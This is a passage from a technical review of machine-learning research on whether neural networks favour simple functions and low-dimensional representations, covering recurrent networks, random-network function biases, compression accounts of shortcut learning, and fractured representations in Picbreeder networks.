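High-rank weights can produce activity that looks low-dimensional, as in Hawes and Nolan's networks. In Qian and Pehlevan's networks without a noise penalty, the rank of the weights grew steadily as λ fell, but the participation ratio of the activity stayed small. The last stages of amplification accounted for most of the variance, while the earlier stages had more influence on the output.

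For example, suppose a signal passes through three hidden directions and grows tenfold at each step, with sizes of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. If each direction is active in turn for equally long, the last holds 99% of the total squared activity and the first only 0.01%. The participation ratio, calculated without centring the activity, is 1.02. But adding 0.01 to the first direction while the signal is there doubles the output, while adding 0.01 to the last changes it by only 1%. The output therefore depends on all three directions, even though PCA would suggest that the network needs only the last.

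Hawes and Nolan found that a component with little variance can be essential to performance. A direction can even have a large effect because the network keeps its activity small and amplifies it later. A large component can also have little effect, as in the networks with large output weights that Schuessler and colleagues trained in 2023.

The difference may matter in the brain. Recordings from anterior lateral motor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, suggest that directions with little variance can strongly affect a mouse's choice. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce the part of the recorded activity that separates left choices from right ones. They trained 20 networks for each combination of noise level and λ, and left most of the response period out of training to test how well the networks predicted it.

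An intermediate λ gave the best predictions. The choice signal decayed too quickly when activity was penalized heavily, and it did not decay when weights were penalized heavily. As the penalty on activity increased, pushes along directions outside the main task-related ones became more likely to reverse the choice. Networks held a choice through unusually long delays only if they were trained with noise. Other circuits could behave in the same way, but the minimum-norm network was a poor match for this one.

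Measures of explained variance should therefore be paired with a causal test. In an artificial network, a researcher can push the hidden state the same small distance along each direction at several times and record how the output changes. Removing a whole component is a different test because removing a larger component disturbs the state more. Timing also matters because a direction may affect the output only while the signal is passing through it.

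### What learning can reveal

Networks with the same low-rank function can still learn differently. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, analysed linear networks with recurrent weights uvᵀ/N, input weights m and readout weights w. If the network starts at rest, its hidden state is always a combination of two vectors:

h(t) = κ₁(t)m + κ₂(t)u

Four dot products, w · m, w · u, v · m and v · u, determine κ₁, κ₂ and the output. Six other quantities affect the gradient but not the output: m · u, w · v and the squared lengths of the four vectors. These ten numbers determine how the output changes during training, however many units the network has.

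Ger and Barak built two networks with the same first four numbers but different values for some of the other six. Their outputs were identical, even with noise added to the input. When both networks were trained on a new task, only one stalled on a plateau. Watching a network learn can therefore reveal differences that are not visible in its current behaviour. The analysis assumes rank-1 weights, so it does not explain why training produces them.

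The hidden quantities can also change without affecting the function. When Ger and Barak trained a linear network on task A, then task B, then A again, ordinary gradient descent returned all ten numbers to their earlier values, because gradient descent with very small steps keeps the matrix wwᵀ + vvᵀ − mmᵀ − uuᵀ constant. When they added random noise to the training targets, the six hidden quantities drifted while the function stayed almost the same.

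Such a drift can change the measured dimension of the representation. It leaves κ₁ and κ₂ unchanged, but the arrangement of the full hidden vectors also depends on the lengths of m and u and the angle between them. Suppose κ₁ and κ₂ vary independently by equal amounts, and m and u have the same length. If m and u are perpendicular, the participation ratio is 2. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, the participation ratio is 1.1, although the network computes the same function.

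## Whether simple functions bring simple representations

Neural networks favour simple functions even before training. Researchers have documented this bias more thoroughly than the bias toward simple representations, but it does not by itself explain the low-dimensional activity and shared attractors of trained networks. A network can compute a simple function with a complicated representation, and the reverse is also possible. The function constrains the representation only under further conditions, such as small weights.

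### Simple functions are common among random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how often random weights produce each possible function. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and one binary output. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of input values, so a list of 128 outputs fully describes a function, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists. The network can express almost all of these functions. If they were all equally likely, random weights would almost never produce the same function twice.

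Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights up to 10 billion times and recorded the function each time. Some functions came up again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2¹²⁸),

which is about 1.1% for the most common function and 0.001% for the thousandth. If the formula also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

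They then plotted each function's probability against the Lempel–Ziv complexity of its list of outputs, which is low when the list keeps repeating earlier patterns. All the high-probability functions had low complexity, in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, ten more bits of complexity lower the maximum probability about a thousandfold. Under the theory, any bias will follow this bound, but the theory does not prove that a given network is biased, so the argument depends on the sampling. The choice of distribution for the random weights made very little difference. A four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images showed a similar bias under another measure of complexity.

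A function can be simple by one complexity measure and complex by another. The parity function gives 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. Its list of outputs begins 0110 1001, and the rest can be generated by repeatedly appending a copy of everything so far with 0 and 1 swapped. Parity is therefore simple when measured by the length of the rule that generates its outputs. But changing any single input changes the output, so parity is as complex as possible by a measure based on sensitivity.

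### From random networks to trained ones

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested whether this bias affects what trained networks learn. To weaken the bias without changing the architecture, they used tanh networks with large initial weights. Large weights make these networks chaotic, so small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and the bias weakens. In ReLU networks, the size of the initial weights barely affects the bias.

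Researchers trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. Networks with an initial weight scale of 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with a scale of 8 usually learned more complex ones. The networks with larger initial weights made far more test errors on simple targets, but both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

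The networks with large weights still had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. At a weight scale of 1, the fall in each function's probability cancels this growth almost exactly, so a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At a scale of 8, the probability falls too slowly to cancel the growth, so most random networks compute complex functions.

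Mingard and colleagues have good evidence that the errors are not due to lazy learning, which large initial weights also encourage. They used random sampling alone to estimate each function's probability under random weights. By Bayes' rule, they then predicted that training would produce each function that fits the training data in proportion to that probability. The predictions captured the main trends for both weight scales, even though the calculation leaves out gradient descent. The functional bias in these networks therefore comes mostly from how weights map to functions, whereas representational simplicity bias is a claim about what training does to hidden activity.

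### When more data favours a more complex function

A preference for simple functions can lead a network to use an unreliable shortcut, such as identifying water birds by the water behind them. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when more data will make a network give up a shortcut. They treat the network as a compressor that has to describe both its model and the labels in the training data. Apart from a part that is the same for every model, the expected cost for N examples is

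cost = bits to describe the model + N × (extra bits per label),

where the extra bits measure how much worse the model predicts the labels than the true probabilities would. A complex model pays its description cost once but saves bits on every example.

Their test uses handwritten digits, and the network must say whether each digit is smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape determines the answer. Its colour also predicts the answer, less reliably, and small watermarks carry further clues for a network that memorises many patterns. Suppose the three strategies have these costs:

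| Strategy | Bits to describe the model | Extra bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Shape and watermarks | 10,000 | 0 |

Using colour gives the shortest total description up to 2,250 examples, because using shape adds 900 bits and saves 0.4 bits per example. Shape then gives the shortest description up to 90,000 examples, after which memorising the watermarks does. The meaning of the colours and watermarks can change in a new setting, so only a network trained on an intermediate amount of data, which would use shape, would be reliable there. Marty and colleagues report that trained networks moved through the same sequence of solutions as the ideal compressor.

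The theory predicts which features determine the output. A network whose output depends on colour might still carry information about shape in its hidden activations, and the description length of its function would not show this.

### Measuring simplicity by polynomial degree

Lempel–Ziv complexity requires a complete list of outputs, which is impossible to make for an image classifier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure how much a function bends between data points instead. They blend one input gradually into another, record the network's output along the way, and fit the resulting curve with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set with one polynomial of each degree. If cₖ is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree k, the effective degree is

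Σ k|cₖ|, or in normalised form Σ k|cₖ| / Σ |cₖ|,

averaged over many pairs of inputs. A curve with c₁ = 3, c₅ = 1 and no other terms has an effective degree of 8, or 2 when normalised.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings. Networks with a higher effective degree had a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Effective degree correlated more closely with this gap than did two measures of sharpness, which estimate how quickly the error rises when the weights change. In image models fine-tuned on ImageNet with blended training images, effective degree still rose as the gap grew, while sharpness fell. Zhang and colleagues reported the best result over several versions of each measure, which makes all the correlations look somewhat stronger.

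Doubling a network's output doubles the first version of effective degree but doesn't change the normalised version. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) describe a related problem with measures that only record how much the output changes, which can rate a simple function as complex because its outputs are large. They instead compare a model's sensitivity to coarse and fine image detail. When they smoothed the activation function of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the older measure stayed at 0.31 to 0.32, while the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity rose from 1.59 to 2.42.

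These measures use only inputs and outputs, so they cannot distinguish the toy networks with hidden vectors (x, 0) and (x, x²).

### Testing the link in both directions

Those toy networks, and the copy padded with noise, show that a simple function can have a complicated representation. Valle Pérez and colleagues provide a less artificial case. They approximate networks by Gaussian processes, which describe infinitely wide networks with random weights. In that limit, the architecture alone determines how similar the hidden vectors for any two inputs are, so fitting the training labels cannot change those similarities. The approximation still closely reproduced how likely real networks were to produce given sets of labels. Much of the preference for simple functions therefore appears even in a theory where the representation does not adapt to the task.

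A complicated function can also have a one-dimensional representation. Suppose a network has a single hidden unit, h = sin(100x), and outputs h. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output goes through about 16 cycles. The hidden activity is still one-dimensional by every measure in this reference, because the complexity is in how h depends on x.

One might object that ReLU units cannot compute a sine directly, so a real network would need many dimensions in an earlier layer. This is true of a network with one hidden layer. To produce a zigzag with 32 straight pieces, it needs at least 31 units, and their activities span at least 31 dimensions. A deeper network can avoid this by folding. Two ReLU units can compute

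t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying t again to the result doubles the number of peaks. After five such layers the output has 32 pieces and 16 peaks, about as many as the sine, but no layer has more than two dimensions.

Gradient descent might never find those weights. But trained networks can also combine a simple representation with an irregular function. In Farrell's experiments, 60 clusters had random labels, and training still compressed the hidden activity of networks with high-dimensional inputs.

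The function does limit the representation in some ways. A linear readout with k independent outputs needs at least k hidden dimensions, and in Turner and Barak's memory tasks, the steepness of a function affected where its values lay along a line attractor. A network can still add dimensions it does not need.

### Conditions that tie the representation to the function

For linear networks with one hidden layer, Braun and colleagues worked out which additional requirements remove this freedom. They asked whether each requirement, added to fitting the training data perfectly, determines how similar the hidden vectors for any two training inputs are:

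| Additional requirement | Are the similarities determined? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Smallest function, measured by the squared entries of W₂W₁ | No |
| Lowest error on a second set of data | No |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the inputs | No |
| Smallest squared hidden activity plus squared readout weights | Yes |
| Least sensitivity to noise in the weights | Yes |
| Smallest squared weights | Yes |

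The second row shows most directly that a simple function need not bring a simple representation. Even if a network computes the smallest linear function that fits the data, its hidden vectors can take almost any arrangement. Good performance on new data does not narrow the possible arrangements either, because that performance depends only on the function.

Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights have different effects, which a network with one input and one hidden unit can illustrate. Let its weights be a and b, with ab = 1, so that the output equals the input. Noise of variance σ² in the input always adds σ² to the average squared error, whatever a and b are. If each weight has noise of variance σ² instead, an input of 1 gives an average squared error of

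σ²(a² + b²) + σ⁴.

For small σ this is about 2σ² when a = b = 1, and about 100σ² when a = 10 and b = 0.1. Noise in the readout weights also penalises all hidden activity, including padding, as in Recanatesi and colleagues' explanation of compression. Robustness to weight noise therefore favours networks with little unnecessary activity.

If the sum of the squared weights is as small as possible, the hidden activity has the same rank as the function, so a low-rank function has a low-rank representation. Their effective ranks can still differ. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the singular values of the hidden activity are proportional to the square roots of the function's. For example, a function with singular values 9 and 1 has an effective rank of 1.4, while its hidden activity has singular values in the ratio 3 to 1 and an effective rank of 1.8.

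Braun and colleagues also compared networks that computed the same function with networks that computed different ones. How well one network's activity predicted another's depended mainly on each network's type of solution, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. Networks with the smallest weights have a fixed pattern of similarity, as do networks with the smallest activity, but the two patterns generally differ. A network of one type may therefore not match a network of the other, even if both compute the same function.

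To see whether the same holds for nonlinear networks, they added unused units to their digit-recognising ReLU networks, duplicated units or rescaled them, without changing the answers on the training images. Without noise, the altered networks had the same test error as the originals. With noise in the weights, they got worse faster than the originals, although averaging across duplicates gave the duplicated networks some protection. With noise in the images, they did not get worse faster.

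Weight decay can supply one of these conditions, but a particular training run may not get close to the smallest possible weights.

### Easier features take up more of the variance

Training can also make a representation look simpler than the function it supports. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs, each through its own output. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others. The networks learned to report both perfectly on new inputs.

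Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. On a plot of the first two principal components, the inputs formed two clusters that differed in the easy feature, and the hard feature had almost no visible effect. The easy feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had fully learned that feature, especially while it was learning the hard one.

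The hard feature's direction still matters to the output, as the weak components do in Hawes and Nolan's networks. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about one feature, without affecting its answer about the other, by moving the hidden vectors along that feature's direction. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a much smaller shift.

They tested two explanations for the gap. The first was that networks learn the easy feature first. Training a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second was that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, each producing different intermediate activity. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". To count all such activity, they measured the variance explained by every combination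 of the four relevant inputs. This alone did not close the gap either, but when they also trained on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared and in some cases reversed slightly.

Factors other than complexity also affected how much variance a feature explained. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, features reported earlier in the output sequence tended to explain more variance near the output.

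*Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, argues that the result is a fairly general feature of learning and cites similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. The strongest counterevidence is in the original experiments. As expected, convolutional networks without residual connections most strongly represented colour, the easiest visual feature to learn, but ResNets trained on the same images most strongly represented shape, the hardest. Simple feedforward networks trained with the Adam optimizer and moderate dropout ended up with a slight bias towards the hard feature. The bias towards easy features is therefore common, but it depends on the combination of architecture, optimizer and task.

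### Fractured and entangled representations

Lampinen and colleagues' networks represented some parts of their function more strongly than others. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise the separate concern that a network might represent the same part several times. Under their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, networks trained for a fixed objective tend to split one concept into separate mechanisms (fracture) and mix mechanisms that should be independent (entanglement). The opposite, a unified factored representation, has one mechanism for each concept.

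Suppose a network has to draw a symmetric picture, with the brightness at horizontal position x given by g(|x|). It can compute |x| and apply a single copy of g, or use separate copies of g for the left and right sides. Both designs produce the same picture, but if one weight in a copy of g changes, the picture stays symmetric in the first design and usually does not in the second.

Kumar and colleagues found a real example in Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from each generation. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. One lineage led to a picture of a skull. They converted the skull's network into a standard layered form, gave that architecture new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the result looked identical to the original.

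Each picture shows a network's output for every possible input, so the two networks computed nearly the same function. One can also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture. In the original network, left–right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, no layer before the output encoded the symmetry, and many units had irregular, finely detailed patterns. Changing a single weight in the original could open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the copy distorted the picture incoherently.

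Kumar and colleagues checked whether the copy's features only look disordered because they do not line up with individual units. The difference remained when they looked at principal components and when they changed the weights in random directions. They got similar results for two other pictures and for networks with only ReLU units.

This is evidence against a general bias towards reuse, because the architecture allowed a simpler, shared representation of the same function and training did not produce it. Training did produce the shared solution in Turner and Barak's recurrent networks. The order of learning may explain the difference. In a recurrent network, the first attractor captures the second task before a separate solution can form. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a skull, so later changes built on that symmetry, whereas the copy learned both sides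 at once.

Braun and colleagues' results suggest another possible reason. Picbreeder altered weights at random in every generation, and people kept the pictures they liked. Networks that survive such changes have to be robust to noise in their weights, and this kind of robustness constrains representations in linear networks.

Gradient descent may not be the main cause of fracture. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce a given picture, without people choosing which images to breed. The resulting networks had far more units and connections than the original Picbreeder networks, which is a hint that a fixed target can lead to fracture under evolution too.

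Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. One of their examples is that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this error, but they acknowledge that its correct answers aren't enough to tell whether it uses one mechanism or several. The example is also weaker evidence than the skull, because GPT-3 got the answer wrong for one kind of object, and such failures cannot show that a correct function has a fractured representation.

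### Can gradient descent find the shared parts?

Later work has tested whether gradient descent can find such representations with help. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent. Many of its hidden units became symmetric. They also took a fully connected network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, retraining after each round. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and made the remaining units more regular.

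Each network's score came from changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero on all three test pictures, so the choice of connections mattered more than their number. Scores peaked at a different depth for each picture, and more complex pictures, measured by how poorly they compress as PNG files, tended to need deeper networks. Since the picture is the network's whole function, this is some evidence that a function's complexity affects which architectures allow reuse, although the relationship was noisy.

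Networks trained with Muon scored higher than those trained with Adam. But in Dragutinović and colleagues' linear networks, a simplified Muon led to worse sharing than ordinary gradient descent. An optimizer may therefore help a network share parts on one problem and hinder it on another.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models choosing the pictures instead of people. This produced a network that draws a skull, and changing its weights mostly left the picture looking like a skull. Its representation was less fractured than that of Kumar and colleagues' trained copy, but it did not separate features such as the eyes and mouth. Open-ended selection may therefore reduce fracture without guaranteeing that a network represents each part separately.

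*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of Kumar's co-authors, adds a penalty to ordinary training. A second network, an autoencoder, learns to compress and reconstruct the main network's hidden activity, and the penalty applies to activity it reconstructs poorly. The autoencoder learns only from the activity it already reconstructs best, so it picks up regular patterns, and the penalty pushes the rest towards them. In networks trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly, this made hidden units more symmetric, though the results varied with the random starting weights and the networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately.

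They also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a standard test of grokking. They used half of the 9,312 possible problems for training and counted the steps until the network answered at least 99% of the rest correctly. The median was 98,000 steps with weight decay alone and 8,000 when they added the most effective version of the penalty, which compressed attention weights. Without weight decay, the same penalty cut the median from 1.255 million steps to 11,000, although two of the eight networks did not reach 99% within 4 million steps. These counts exclude the computation used to train the autoencoder.

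In some versions, an autoencoder with fixed random weights also sped up learning, cutting it to 33,000 steps in one case. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder made activity vary in only a few shared ways, which sped up learning. If they are right, a simpler representation can help a network find a general function sooner, at least on this task. Huh and colleagues' penalty on effective rank made almost no difference to the accuracy of image classifiers, so the benefit may depend on how regular the task is or which kind of simplicity the penalty encourages.
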